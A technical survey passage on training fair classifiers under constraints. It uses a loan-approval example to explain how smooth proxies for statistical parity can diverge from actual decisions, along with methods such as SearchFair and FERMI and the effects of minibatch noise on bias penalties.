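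The conversion to costs is exact and needs no proxy, but the learning program normally minimises a smooth loss, so training still uses a proxy. Agarwal and colleagues' theory avoids this problem by assuming a learner that solves each weighted problem well. The output is again a mixture of classifiers. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2018) points out that the approach covers statistical parity and equalised odds but not predictive parity, which compares how often approved people in each group repay. The set of approved people changes with the classifier, so a decision about one person has no fixed cost.

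| Method | Source of the network's gradient | What changes the penalty or group weights |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy-Lagrangian game | Loss plus a hinge version of the constraint | Actual measure |
| Lagrangian dual training | Loss plus the difference in average outputs | The same difference |
| FairGrad | Cross-entropy, weighted by group | Actual measure on the minibatch |
| Reduction | Weighted examples, usually with a smooth loss | Actual measure |

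### Choosing among saved models

The simplest way to use the actual measure leaves training alone. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Train with any proxy and save the network after each epoch.
2. For each saved network, try a range of thresholds on validation data, and compute the actual gap and the balanced accuracy at each.
3. Discard every combination whose gap exceeds the tolerance.
4. Return the most accurate combination that remains.

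Using the actual measure to select a saved network and threshold can correct for a proxy that drifts away from the measure late in training, and choosing the threshold needs no slope. The accuracy criterion is essential. In the example with equal average scores, a threshold of 0.4 removes the gap only by approving everyone, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.50. If all the saved networks are unfair at every useful threshold, selection cannot produce a good model. SearchFair applies the same kind of check to the strength of the penalty.

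Cotter and colleagues instead rank the saved models once by loss and once by worst violation, then take the model whose worse rank is best. Among models ranked 1st and 3rd, 2nd and 2nd, and 3rd and 1st, they would take the one ranked 2nd on both. This rule balances the two goals but does not check that the chosen model meets the limit. On four of the seven datasets, it gave better test results than keeping the last model. With the additive update on COMPAS, for example, the last model exceeded the limit by 0.033, while the selected one met it and made slightly fewer errors.

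Maheshwari and Perrot keep the models from the last five epochs of every run, then choose the fairest of those within 3 percentage points of the best validation accuracy. All these rules can overfit the data used for selection. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) addresses the related problem within the game by training the model on the proxy with training data and adjusting the penalty weights according to the actual constraints on validation data.

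### Constrained training of neural networks in 2025 and 2026

Methods that adjust penalty weights are now common well beyond fairness. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) describes alternating between updating the network and updating the multipliers as the standard scheme in constrained deep learning. *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses the additive rule, clipped at zero, to train a model that detects false statements made by language models.

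In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) reviewed recent algorithms and found none with theoretical guarantees for training fair neural networks on minibatches, where the constraints are random, non-convex and non-smooth. They tested four algorithms on census income data from Oklahoma, with white and non-white people as the groups. Their constraint limited the difference between the groups' average cross-entropy, so they used the actual bias measures only at the end.

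Two of the algorithms use an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared-violation term to the usual penalty to make training more stable. One of these, SSL-ALM, also keeps the network's weights close to a running average. A third, the switching subgradient method, takes a step to reduce the loss if the violation on a minibatch is small, and otherwise takes a step to reduce the violation. The table shows test results for ordinary training and two of the algorithms. The parity gap is the average distance between each group's approval rate and the mean of the two rates, so it is half the size of SPD. The odds gap is the same quantity computed separately for each true outcome and then averaged.

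| Training | Parity gap | Odds gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.098 | 0.155 | 20.9% |
| SSL-ALM | 0.083 | 0.108 | 22.3% |
| Switching subgradient | 0.103 | 0.168 | 21.2% |

According to the paper's discussion of the training curves, the switching method satisfied its constraint best, yet its decisions were no fairer than the ordinary network's. This would clearly show that a method can satisfy the proxy without improving the actual measure, but the paper later states that the method favoured the loss over the constraint, which would explain the result differently. The switch needs only a value, so a developer could base it on the actual gap and still use the cross-entropy difference for the gradient.

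In a second experiment, with five groups defined by marital status, a fixed penalty performed about as well as the constrained algorithms. But Kliachkin and colleagues had to tune the penalty's weight first, and the results were sensitive to that weight. SSL-ALM was much less sensitive to its settings.

Other work tries to stop the multipliers from oscillating. One method, PI control, makes λ respond to the current violation as well as the accumulated total. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) connects PI control to the augmented Lagrangian, whose solutions have local convergence guarantees even in non-convex problems. That analysis assumes twice-differentiable constraints, so it does not directly cover a λ updated from yes-or-no decisions.

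*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) replaces penalty weights with a final layer that converts each batch of outputs to the closest batch that satisfies the fairness constraint exactly. For statistical parity, however, the constraint applies to average outputs. For the two groups that both average 0.55, the layer would leave every score unchanged, and the actual SPD would still be 0.80.

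## When a low proxy means a fair classifier

A developer who trains against a smooth formula, an adversary or a critic relies on two premises:

1. Training brings the proxy close to zero (or, for an adversary, close to chance).
2. Whenever the proxy is close to zero, the actual measure is close to zero too.

If both premises are true, the trained classifier is fair. The lender can check the first in the training log. The second can be false even on the training data, where the lender knows every decision, group and outcome, so sampling error can't be the cause. It was false for the two groups with equal average scores, because their approval rates differed by 80 percentage points.

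### The proxy gap

For SPD and a smooth formula g, the proxy gap is

SPD − SPD proxy = (average of ŷᵢ − g(sᵢ) over women) − (average of ŷᵢ − g(sᵢ) over men)

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, call this the surrogate-fairness gap. SPD is the proxy plus the gap, so

|SPD| ≤ |proxy| + |proxy gap|

Training pushes down only the first term on the right. Nothing in the loss limits the second.

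The gap is the difference between g's average error for women and its average error for men, so it can be small even when g does not follow the decisions closely. If g understates both approval rates by 0.30, the errors cancel and the gap is zero, but if it understates the women's rate by 0.30 and the men's by 0.10, the gap is 0.20. The risk is therefore greatest when the two groups' scores have differently shaped distributions.

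A steep sigmoid keeps the gap small if few people score near the threshold. Suppose g is at least 1 − γ for everyone the classifier approves and at most γ for everyone it refuses. If SPD is positive, the gap is at most γ times the sum of the women's approval rate and the men's refusal rate, which is γ × (1 + SPD). Solving for SPD, and treating negative values the same way, gives

|SPD| ≤ (|proxy| + γ) / (1 − γ)

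At a temperature of 0.01, the example with equal averages has γ = 0.0067 and a proxy of 0.788. The bound is 0.80, which equals the actual SPD. A developer could guarantee an SPD below 0.05 with a proxy of 0.03 and a γ of 0.019, but at this temperature that γ requires every score to be at least about 0.04 from the threshold.

Yao and colleagues state a stronger bound, ½ × |proxy| + γ, which would limit the SPD in the same example to 0.40, but it does not hold for the sigmoid in their theorem. Their proof assumes a curve that is symmetric around zero and runs from −1 to 1, whereas the sigmoid runs from 0 to 1. The assumed curve doubles the proxy, which explains the factor of ½.

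They also propose balanced surrogates, a way to reduce the gap during training. The program trains a classifier, measures its actual SPD, and multiplies one group's curve by the factor that makes the proxy equal that SPD. It then retrains with the new formula and repeats, averaging each new factor with the previous one to prevent oscillation. In tests on census, bank marketing and reoffending data, this made classifiers fairer when the formula had no upper limit, as with the log-odds. With sigmoids, whose gap was already small, it sometimes made classifiers slightly less fair.

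The correction can also fail. In the example with equal averages, scaling group B's scores would require a factor of (0.55 − 0.80)/0.55 = −0.45. The method doesn't allow negative factors, so it reverts to the uncorrected formula. Scaling group A's scores instead gives a usable factor of 2.45, so whether the correction works depends on which group the developer scales.

### Shifting the boundary without changing the proxy

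Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, found a more general weakness in the linear formula, which compares the groups' average log-odds. Most classifiers add a constant b, the intercept, to everyone's log-odds. Raising b by 1 raises both groups' averages by 1, so the difference stays the same. But raising b also moves the boundary and can change who gets a loan.

Suppose four women each have log-odds of 0.5, while two men have log-odds of 2 and two have −1, so both groups average 0.5. The table shows the effect of shifting the intercept.

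| Shift in b | Women approved | Men approved | Actual SPD | Difference in average log-odds | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | +0.50 | 0 | +0.05 |
| −1 | 0% | 50% | −0.50 | 0 | −0.05 |
| +1.5 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | +0.08 |
| −3 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | −0.07 |

The linear proxy is zero in every row, although the first row strongly favours women and the second strongly favours men. The difference in average scores changes with the intercept, because the conversion from log-odds to scores is not linear. It has the right sign in the first two rows but is only a tenth of the size of the actual SPD, and it is furthest from zero in the row where the actual SPD is 0.

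Because the linear proxy does not depend on the intercept, a fairness term built on it does not affect how far the boundary is shifted, which is determined only by the ordinary loss. Choosing a new threshold afterwards can still correct the boundary's position without changing the linear proxy.

Lohaus and colleagues also tested whether the problem occurs with real data by training classifiers with Zafar and colleagues' covariance limit set to zero. The classifiers compared each person with up to 1,000 training examples, using either a linear kernel, which gives a straight boundary, or an RBF kernel, which allows a curved one. The table shows average absolute values on test data over ten runs. The proxy is the difference between the groups' average outputs.

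| Data | Boundary | Proxy | Actual SPD | SPD without the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | Straight | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Dutch census | Curved | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Straight | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| US census income | Curved | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| CelebA (smiling in photographs) | Straight | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The second premise held well in the first and third rows. In the last two, the constraint almost eliminated the proxy but barely changed the decisions. Sampling error cannot explain the CelebA result, because the test set contained more than 190,000 images. Flexible models often did worse than models with straight boundaries, partly because they can satisfy the formula by changing their outputs for a few people. But the CelebA result shows that a simple model can also have a low proxy without making fair decisions.

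The choice of settings also affects fairness. In these tests, Lohaus and colleagues picked the kernel width and other settings for accuracy. When they instead picked the fairest settings among those with at least 90% of the best accuracy, the constrained classifiers became about as fair as the best alternatives on most datasets, but they remained unfair on CelebA with a straight boundary.

In 2018, Donini and colleagues gave a guarantee for the linear formula that |SPD| is at most the linear proxy plus a term Δ, which depends on how far the classifier's outputs are, on average, from its decisions. But Δ is non-convex, so training does not keep it small, and the developer can only compute it once the classifier is finished. By then, as Lohaus and colleagues point out, it is just as easy to compute the SPD itself.

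### Bounds that leave no solution

Wu and colleagues tried to obtain a guarantee in 2019 by placing the SPD between two proxies. With d for a person's log-odds or other signed output, the bounds are

upper = (average of max(0, 1 + d) over women) + (average of max(0, 1 − d) over men) − 1

lower = (average of min(1, d) over women) + (average of min(1, −d) over men) − 1

The SPD always lies between the lower and upper bounds. If training could bring the upper bound below 0.05 and the lower bound above −0.05, the second premise would hold by construction. Both constraints are convex, so a program can find the best classifier that meets them.

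But no classifier can meet them. For any one person, the two expressions inside the averages differ by 1 if d is between −1 and 1, and by |d| otherwise. Their averages therefore differ by at least 1 in each group, which puts the upper bound at least 2 above the lower one. The smallest limit that both bounds can satisfy at once is therefore 1, which no SPD exceeds.

Wu and colleagues convert the developer's limit into separate limits on the two bounds, using the most extreme values that the SPD and the bounds can take. Even with these limits, no classifier satisfied both constraints for any allowed gap of 1.13 or less in an artificial dataset of 600 points that Lohaus and colleagues constructed. When the developer allowed no negative SPD, even a limit of 1.95 on the positive side left no solution. The theorem behind the guarantee is correct, but on this dataset either no classifier satisfies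 the constraints or every classifier already meets the developer's limit.

### SearchFair

Lohaus and colleagues responded with SearchFair, a method that does not need the second premise. It minimises

loss + λ × R + β × (size of the weights)

where R is a convex proxy and β a fixed positive number. R keeps its sign. An ordinary penalty uses the absolute value or square of the proxy and so aims for zero, but this one keeps pushing in the same direction as λ grows, past zero and into a bias against the other group. The search looks for the λ at which the actual SPD changes sign:

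1. Train with λ = 0 and measure the SPD. If it is positive, use Wu and colleagues' upper bound as R. If it is negative, use minus the lower bound.
2. Train with λ = 1 and check that the SPD now has the opposite sign. If not, try another range or another proxy.
3. Train with λ halfway between the two values and measure the SPD again. Keep the half of the range whose ends have opposite signs.
4. Repeat step 3 until ten halvings have narrowed the range to about 0.001. Return the classifier at whichever end has the smaller |SPD|.

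The search works because of a continuity theorem, according to which the SPD of the trained classifier changes gradually with λ. The proof has two parts. First, the penalty on the size of the weights makes the objective strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount m in every direction. It then has a single minimum, which cannot jump. If |R| is at most B, two values λ and λ′ give classifiers whose distance from each other is at most

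√(8B/m) × √|λ − λ′|

Second, a small change in the classifier changes few decisions, as long as no noticeable share of the population lies exactly on the boundary. The SPD therefore changes gradually with λ, and because it goes from positive to negative, it must be exactly zero at some λ. On a finite dataset, the SPD moves in small steps, and the search finds the step that crosses zero.

On CelebA with a straight boundary, SearchFair reduced the SPD to 0.02, while the linear proxy stayed at 0.42. The covariance-constrained classifier had a linear proxy of 0.02 but an SPD of 0.21. A low linear proxy was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a fair classifier on these data. The error rate was 19% for SearchFair and 16% for the constrained classifier.

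The theorem does not guarantee accuracy. On the US census data, SearchFair's error rate was 24% with either kernel, equal to that of a classifier that gives everyone the same prediction. Lohaus and colleagues prove separately that a fair and accurate classifier exists if there is a good enough measure of similarity between people, but SearchFair does not check that condition.

Neural networks do not satisfy the convexity assumption, so a tiny change in λ can make training converge to a different minimum. In the earlier example, training switched between a model with a gap of 0.12 and one with no gap.

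### Fairness-aware Fisher consistency

A proxy can measure bias poorly and still lead training to the right decisions. In a theory published in November 2026, Song and colleagues compare two complete objectives, one that counts yes-or-no decisions and one that replaces those counts with smooth curves. They ask when minimizing the smooth objective gives the same decisions as minimizing the original.

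For the lender, let r be the share of men in the population. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the yes-or-no objective for SPD is, apart from a constant,

½ × (error rate) − λ × r(1 − r) × SPD

Lowering the loss means making fewer mistakes or raising women's approval rate relative to men's. As in SearchFair, the fairness term is signed, so it can keep falling below zero.

Now take an applicant whose features imply a probability p of repaying and a probability m of being a man. The best classifier approves this applicant if

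p − ½ > λ × (m − r)

Applicants whose features are more typical of men therefore need a higher chance of repaying. The classifier applies this rule without knowing anyone's sex.

The smooth objective is the average over people of L(d) − λ × M(d), where L is the loss curve (L₊ for people who repay, L₋ for people who default) and M is the fairness curve (M₁ for men, M₀ for women). It has fairness-aware Fisher consistency if, for every combination of p and m with a clear right decision, putting d on the wrong side of the boundary makes the objective strictly higher than the best choice of d does.

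Testing every combination would be impractical. Song and colleagues prove that it is enough to check the slopes of the four curves at d = 0, provided that the curves are convex and each applicant's expected cost is strictly convex with a finite lower limit:

1. L₊′ < L₋′
2. L₊′ − L₋′ = M₁′ − M₀′
3. ½ L₊′ + ½ L₋′ = λ × [r M₁′ + (1 − r) M₀′]

The first condition ensures that a higher chance of repaying pushes the score up. The second gives λ the same meaning in both objectives, so that a unit of fairness pressure has the same weight relative to a unit of evidence about repayment. The third ensures that there is no push in either direction on the score at the boundary for an applicant with p = ½ and m = r, for whom either decision is equally good.

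The proof looks at the slope of one applicant's expected cost at d = 0:

p L₊′ + (1 − p) L₋′ − λ × [m M₁′ + (1 − m) M₀′]

Conditions 2 and 3 reduce this to

(L₊′ − L₋′) × [(p − ½) − λ(m − r)]

The first factor is negative by condition 1, and the second is positive exactly when approval is the right decision. In that case the loss is decreasing at d = 0 and, because it is convex, reaches its minimum at a positive d, which means approval. For applicants whom the best classifier refuses, the second factor is negative, so the minimum is at a negative d, which means refusal.

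Equal opportunity has a similar set of conditions. These conditions have to cover every combination of p and m, so a smooth objective that fails them may still work on a particular population. Song and colleagues construct a case with two types of applicant in which the loss curves slope the wrong way but the decisions are still right.

### Checking logistic regression with the covariance formula

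Zafar and colleagues' combination of cross-entropy and covariance uses these four curves:

| Applies to | Curve | Slope at d = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| People who repay | ln(1 + e^(−d)) | −½ |
| People who default | ln(1 + e^d) | ½ |
| Men | (r − 1) × d | r − 1 |
| Women | r × d | r |

The first condition holds because −½ is less than ½. The second holds because both differences are −1. For the third, the left side is ½ × (−½) + ½ × ½ = 0, and the right side is λ × [r(r − 1) + (1 − r)r] = 0. All three conditions hold for any share of men.

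Training then moves each applicant's score towards p − λ(m − r). With equal numbers of women and men (r = 0.5) and λ = 0.5, an applicant with p = 0.60 and m = 0.80 gets a score of 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45 and is refused a loan. An applicant with p = 0.45 and m = 0.20 gets a score of 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 and is granted one. The yes-or-no objective leads to the same two decisions.

This is the same linear formula that does not change when the intercept shifts, so its value indicates little about the SPD. That is compatible with the consistency result, which depends on the formula's effect on each applicant at the boundary and on a loss that fixes where the boundary lies. The theory does not show that a proxy of zero implies an SPD of zero, so it does not support the second premise.

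The second condition is easy to violate by accident, but the damage is limited because the classifier is still optimal, though for a different trade-off from the one the developer chose. For example, if a developer uses the difference in average log-odds instead of the covariance, the fairness slopes are 1/(r(1 − r)) times as large. With groups of equal size, that factor is four, so setting λ to 0.1 produces the decisions that are best for λ = 0.4.

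### The largest penalty weight

The covariance formula has no limit, and neither does the log-odds, so too large a λ leaves the objective without a minimum. The expected cost for one applicant is

ln(1 + e^d) − [p − λ(m − r)] × d

Suppose an applicant has p = 0.10 and m = 0.90, again with equal groups. At λ = 0.5, the term in square brackets is 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10. As d falls towards minus infinity, the logarithm approaches zero and the rest of the expression falls by 0.10 for each unit that d falls. Their sum therefore has no lower bound, and neither does the whole objective.

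To avoid this, p − λ(m − r) has to lie between 0 and 1 for every type of applicant in the population. The largest permissible λ is therefore the smallest value of

- p/(m − r) among applicants with m above r, and
- (1 − p)/(r − m) among applicants with m below r.

For the applicant above, the limit is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. One small group of men who are almost certain to default can bring the limit close to zero for everyone. In a simulation, Song and colleagues had to confine the features to a bounded region because the limit would otherwise have been zero. Within that region, the limit was 1.18. Results stayed close to the best possible below 1.18 and worsened steeply above it. An exponential loss avoids the limit because it grows faster than any linear fairness term.

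In a credit experiment, the classifier's fairness depended heavily on λ. The data covered 150,000 borrowers, and the classifier predicted which would fall seriously behind on payments. The fairness measure was EOD between borrowers under 25 and everyone else. With a support vector machine, absolute EOD was 0.127 at λ = 0, 0.0015 at λ = 0.9 and 0.489 at λ = 2. Song and colleagues attribute the increase at high λ to leaving the permitted range. With logistic regression, absolute EOD was smallest near λ = 0.4.

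The theory predicted neither of the two best values. A developer has to find them by measuring the actual gap, as SearchFair does automatically. The figure of 0.0015 is also less precise than it looks, because only about 217 of the borrowers who fell behind were under 25. A different decision for one of them would change the group's true positive rate by 0.005.

### From a lower loss to better decisions

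Real training stops somewhere above the minimum. A calibration inequality translates the remaining distance in the smooth objective into a limit on the remaining distance in the yes-or-no objective. For logistic regression with the covariance formula, Song and colleagues prove that

excess in the yes-or-no objective ≤ √(½ × excess in the smooth objective)

where the excess is the distance above the lowest possible value. An excess of 0.02 in the smooth objective guarantees at most 0.10 in the other, and 0.0002 guarantees at most 0.01. Because of the square root, each tenfold improvement in the guarantee requires a hundredfold improvement in training. For a support vector machine with equal cost weights and a linear fairness term for equal opportunity, the relation is direct, and the second excess is no larger than the first.

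The inequality limits the sum of error and bias, so it limits bias alone less tightly. With equal groups and λ = 0.5, SPD has a weight of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 in the objective. With an excess of 0.01, a classifier could still have the same error rate as the best one and an SPD 0.08 further from the intended value. This difference alone exceeds a tolerance of 0.05.

### Finite models and curved formulas

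Both the consistency result and the inequality compare a classifier with the best one among all possible functions, for a known population. A lender's linear model may be unable to represent p − λ(m − r) for every applicant. Improving the fit for some applicants can then worsen it for others, so the proof, which treats each applicant separately, no longer determines the model's decisions. Training on a finite sample adds further error.

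The theorem also requires convex fairness curves, which excludes average scores, tanh and the sigmoid with a temperature. A short calculation extends the argument to average scores. Suppose the lender adds to the cross-entropy λ′ times the covariance between the score and being a man. At the boundary, the score rises by ¼ for each unit of log-odds, so the fairness term has a quarter of the slope it had in the linear formula. The resulting decisions are the best ones for λ = λ′/4, provided that λ′ × (m − r) stays between −1 and 1 for everyone. Within that range, each applicant's total loss is convex even though the fairness curve is not. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, a large weight cannot drive the loss to minus infinity.

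For a sigmoid with a temperature of 0.01, the same calculation allows only values of λ′ × (m − r) between about −0.004 and 0.004. Outside that range, the loss for an applicant can have two low points, one on each side of the boundary, and gradient descent may settle in the wrong one. The steep sigmoid measures the SPD much better than average scores do, but it loses this guarantee at a far smaller penalty weight.

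### What a guarantee for a critic would need

The simplest guarantee for a bias critic would limit its prediction error. If the prediction b were always within 0.02 of the actual SPD, then |SPD| ≤ |b| + 0.02, and training until |b| fell below 0.03 would meet a tolerance of 0.05. But the limit would have to hold for every classifier that training might reach, and the critic learns only from earlier classifiers. Measuring the finished classifier's SPD would reveal the critic's error, but then the developer would no longer need the prediction. Donini and colleagues' guarantee has the same weakness.

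A guarantee based on consistency would have to be about the critic's slopes. The proof by Song and colleagues adds up a separate loss for each person. Savani and colleagues' multiplicative loss cannot be split by person, because its coefficient depends on the predicted bias of a whole minibatch.

A critic that averages one output per person, combined with an additive loss, would fit the theory better. Approving an applicant changes the expected SPD in proportion to r − m, so the critic's slope at the boundary would also have to be proportional to r − m. An ideal critic can estimate m from the classifier's features, but ordinary critic training does not enforce this proportionality.

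Because the critic's input leaves out the classifier's last layer, the critic also cannot detect changes in the intercept. It would predict the same bias for all four rows of the table of shifted boundaries until it was trained again. The final choice of threshold partly compensates for this.

A guarantee like SearchFair's would not depend on the critic, because it needs neither convexity nor an accurate proxy. Suppose a developer has saved two networks with the same architecture, one with a positive SPD and one with a negative SPD. Moving the weights in a straight line from the first network to the second changes every score gradually. If no noticeable share of people ever scores exactly at the threshold, the SPD must pass through zero, and the developer can find the crossing by repeatedly halving the interval. But the network at the crossing may predict badly, so the developer would also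 have to measure its balanced accuracy.

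## Noise from small batches and small groups

A proxy can mislead a lender even when the lender measures everything exactly, and training adds noise. Most methods measure bias on a minibatch of perhaps 64 people, and approval rates computed from so few people vary by chance. A classifier that approves half of the women and half of the men will show an SPD beyond the 0.05 tolerance on about 71% of such minibatches.

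### How far off a minibatch can be

The standard error of SPD is the typical distance between its value on a minibatch and its true value. If the minibatch contains n_w women and n_m men, and the classifier approves shares p_w and p_m of the two groups overall, then

SE = √(p_w(1 − p_w)/n_w + p_m(1 − p_m)/n_m)

With 64 people in two equal groups and an approval rate of one half, this is √(0.25/32 + 0.25/32) = 0.125, or two and a half times the tolerance.

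EOD is noisier because it uses only people whose true outcome is positive. If they make up a quarter of each group, the minibatch contains 8 such women and 8 such men. With a true positive rate of one half, the standard error is √(0.25/8 + 0.25/8) = 0.25. With a true positive rate of 0.75, as in the lender's table, it is still 0.22.

The noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so halving the noise takes four times as many people. A standard error of 0.05 would take 400 people for SPD and 1,600 for EOD.

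Noise this large often reverses the sign of the measured bias. If the true SPD is +0.05, about 30% of minibatches of 64 give a negative estimate. A penalty computed on one of these would push the classifier to favour women even more.

Smooth formulas are less noisy because scores usually vary less than decisions. If each group's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference in average scores has a standard error of 0.05 for the same 64 people.

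### Minibatches with no one from a group

The noise is worse for small groups, and some minibatches contain none of their members. If a group makes up a share q of the data, a random minibatch of n people misses it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The table gives the figures for n = 64, again assuming that a quarter of people have a positive outcome. The standard errors also assume that the minibatch contains the expected number of people from each group.

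| Group's share of the data | Standard error of SPD | Chance of no members | Chance of no members with a positive outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.13 | 0% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.1% | 20% |
| 5% | 0.29 | 4% | 45% |
| 2% | 0.45 | 27% | 73% |

If a batch has no members of a group, that group's approval rate is zero divided by zero, which most software represents as "not a number". If that value enters the loss, a single update can spread it to every weight and ruin the network.

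A program can skip such minibatches, but for EOD and a group of 2% it would then skip almost three quarters of them. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead adds 2 to each group's size in the denominator, so that the denominator is never zero. This has little effect on a whole dataset. With 50 women and 200 men, half of each approved, the rates become 25/52 = 0.48 and 100/202 = 0.50. But on a minibatch of 64 men, half of them approved, and no women, the women's rate would be 0/2 = 0 and the men's 32/66 = 0.48, so a fair classifier would appear to have a gap of 48 percentage points.

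### How the absolute value turns noise into bias

Chance errors in SPD are as often positive as negative, so they cancel over many minibatches. They stop cancelling if the program takes the absolute value on each minibatch first, because +0.10 and −0.10 then both count as 0.10. For a perfectly fair classifier, the average absolute SPD is approximately

SE × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 × SE

If two equal-sized groups have the same true approval rate of one half, the measured gap between them has a standard error of 1/√n, where n is the total number of people. Sampling noise alone then produces an average absolute gap of about 0.80/√n. That is 0.10 for a minibatch of 64, twice the tolerance of 0.05, and 0.07 for detoxai's default minibatch of 128. The average falls to 0.05 only at about 255 people, or about 1,020 for EOD.

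The error is small while a classifier is still very biased. The census networks that Savani and colleagues started from had an average SPD of −0.198, and minibatches of 64 would give an average absolute value of 0.204. As training reduces the bias, noise comes to make up most of the measured value, and this happens when the program has to check whether the classifier is fair enough.

The noise also distorts the gradient. A fair classifier with approval rate p has an average absolute SPD of about 1.6 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest at p = 0.5 and zero if the lender approves everyone or no one. Training can therefore lower the penalty by moving the approval rate towards 0 or 1, without improving fairness. With a smooth formula, the same effect makes everyone's scores more alike.

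Savani and colleagues' bootstrap argument holds for the average of the bias critic's signed predictions, but their loss takes the absolute value of each prediction b separately, so these errors don't cancel out. Even if the critic predicted every minibatch's SPD exactly, |b| would average 0.10 for a perfectly fair classifier. In the earlier example with λ = 5 and a penalty that starts at 0.04, the coefficient on the cross-entropy would average about 1.3 instead of 1, so the penalty would never switch off.

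A critic that could not distinguish between minibatches would do better here, since it would predict 0 for all of them. Between these extremes, a critic that explains a share R² of the variation in minibatch bias gives an average |b| of about 0.10 × √R², which exceeds 0.05 once R² is above 0.25. Beyond that point, predicting minibatch bias more accurately makes the critic worse at identifying a fair classifier. A developer can avoid this by averaging the signed predictions over several minibatches before taking the absolute value. The average over four minibatches of 64 has about as much noise as one minibatch of 256.

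Auditors face the same error when they summarise disparities across many groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove that the average absolute deviation between groups overstates the true disparity, and they give an exact formula for the variance:

expected variance between groups = true variance + average sampling variance

If a model classifies 80% of the people in each of ten groups correctly, the true variance in accuracy between groups is 0. But if the auditor tests only 50 people per group, the expected measured variance is 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032, a standard deviation of almost 6 percentage points. Estimating the uncertainty with bootstrap samples adds more sampling noise, which roughly doubles the 0.0032. Lum and colleagues subtract both sources of noise. On census income data, the usual summaries showed statistically significant disparities, but the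 corrected one did not.

### Penalties that are correct on average

Minibatch training tolerates noise well if the gradient estimate is statistically unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. Cross-entropy gives unbiased gradient estimates because the loss on the whole dataset is an average over people, which a random minibatch estimates without systematic error. Absolute and squared differences between groups do not. Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022) prove in *Metrizing Fairness* that a broad family of such penalties is, on average, at least as large on a sample as in the population.

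Their remedy applies to squared penalties, and the squared difference in average scores is the simplest case. Suppose half of each group scores 0.2 and half scores 0.8, so the true difference is 0, and each minibatch contains two women and two men. The usual estimate squares the difference between the two averages. The corrected estimate is

(product of the two women's scores) + (product of the two men's scores) − 2 × (women's average) × (men's average)

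| Minibatch | Probability | Usual estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group has one high and one low score | 1/4 | 0 | −0.18 |
| One group has two high scores, the other two low | 1/8 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Only one group has one high and one low score | 1/2 | 0.09 | 0 |
| All four scores are the same | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0 |

The usual estimate is too high on average because squaring a group's average multiplies each person's score by itself. This squares the person's chance deviation, and squares are never negative, so they cannot cancel out. The chance deviations of two different people are independent, so their product averages zero. The corrected estimate therefore uses only products of different people's scores. It is sometimes negative, even though the squared difference it estimates cannot be.

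Rychener and colleagues use the same correction but replace the product of two scores with a different function of them. In their experiments, the penalty is proportional to the energy distance, which is twice the average distance between a woman's score and a man's, minus the average distance between two women's scores, minus the average distance between two men's. The energy distance is zero only if the two groups have the same distribution of scores. For the two groups that both average 0.55, it is 0.16, whereas the average-score formula gives 0.

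The correction needs at least two people from each group. When data arrive as a stream, the program keeps adding people until the minibatch reaches its target size and contains two from each group. This rule introduces a new bias into the prediction loss, because an extended minibatch always ends with someone from the rarer group. Rychener and colleagues correct for it by giving the two members of the rarer group half the weight of everyone else. With a fixed dataset, the program can draw a set number from each group, in proportion to the group's size. With suitable step sizes, training then converges, in expectation, to a point where the gradient of the true objective is zero.

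They compared the corrected and uncorrected gradients on a prediction task with simulated data. With minibatches of 4, uncorrected training stopped improving after about 500 examples, at a high loss. With minibatches of 50, it learned more slowly but was still improving after 4,000 examples. Corrected training with minibatches of 4 was fast and accurate. In a second test, on a drug-use dataset with 1,413 training examples, the uncorrected classifiers' fairness and accuracy depended heavily on the batch size, while the corrected classifiers were accurate and fair at almost every size.

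Other penalties need a different trick. Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, introduce FERMI, which penalises a measure of dependence between the decision and the group:

D = Σ P(decision, group)² / (P(decision) × P(group)) − 1

The sum runs over every combination of decision and group. For the lender's table, D is 0.0016. Estimating it from a minibatch goes wrong because it divides one noisy quantity by another. Lowy and colleagues remove the division with an identity. For any a and any positive b,

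a²/b = the largest value of 2wa − w²b over all numbers w

If a and b are averages over people, the right-hand side is also an average over people for a fixed w, so even one randomly chosen person gives an unbiased estimate. The program adjusts w to increase the objective and the classifier to decrease it, much as in adversarial training. Lowy and colleagues prove that this converges with any batch size, including one. They list several earlier methods whose gradients are biased, including Zhang and colleagues' adversarial debiasing. The projection step in adversarial debiasing also divides one minibatch quantity by another.

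*Dr. FERMI* (2023) extends this approach and, for the same reason, rewrites its objective as an average over the training data. According to the paper, computing the original formula on each minibatch is simpler but does not converge and may produce unfair models.

An unbiased gradient doesn't remove the proxy gap. FERMI computes its probabilities from the scores, so for the two groups whose scores both average 0.55, D is exactly 0 even though their approval rates differ.

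### Fairness overfitting

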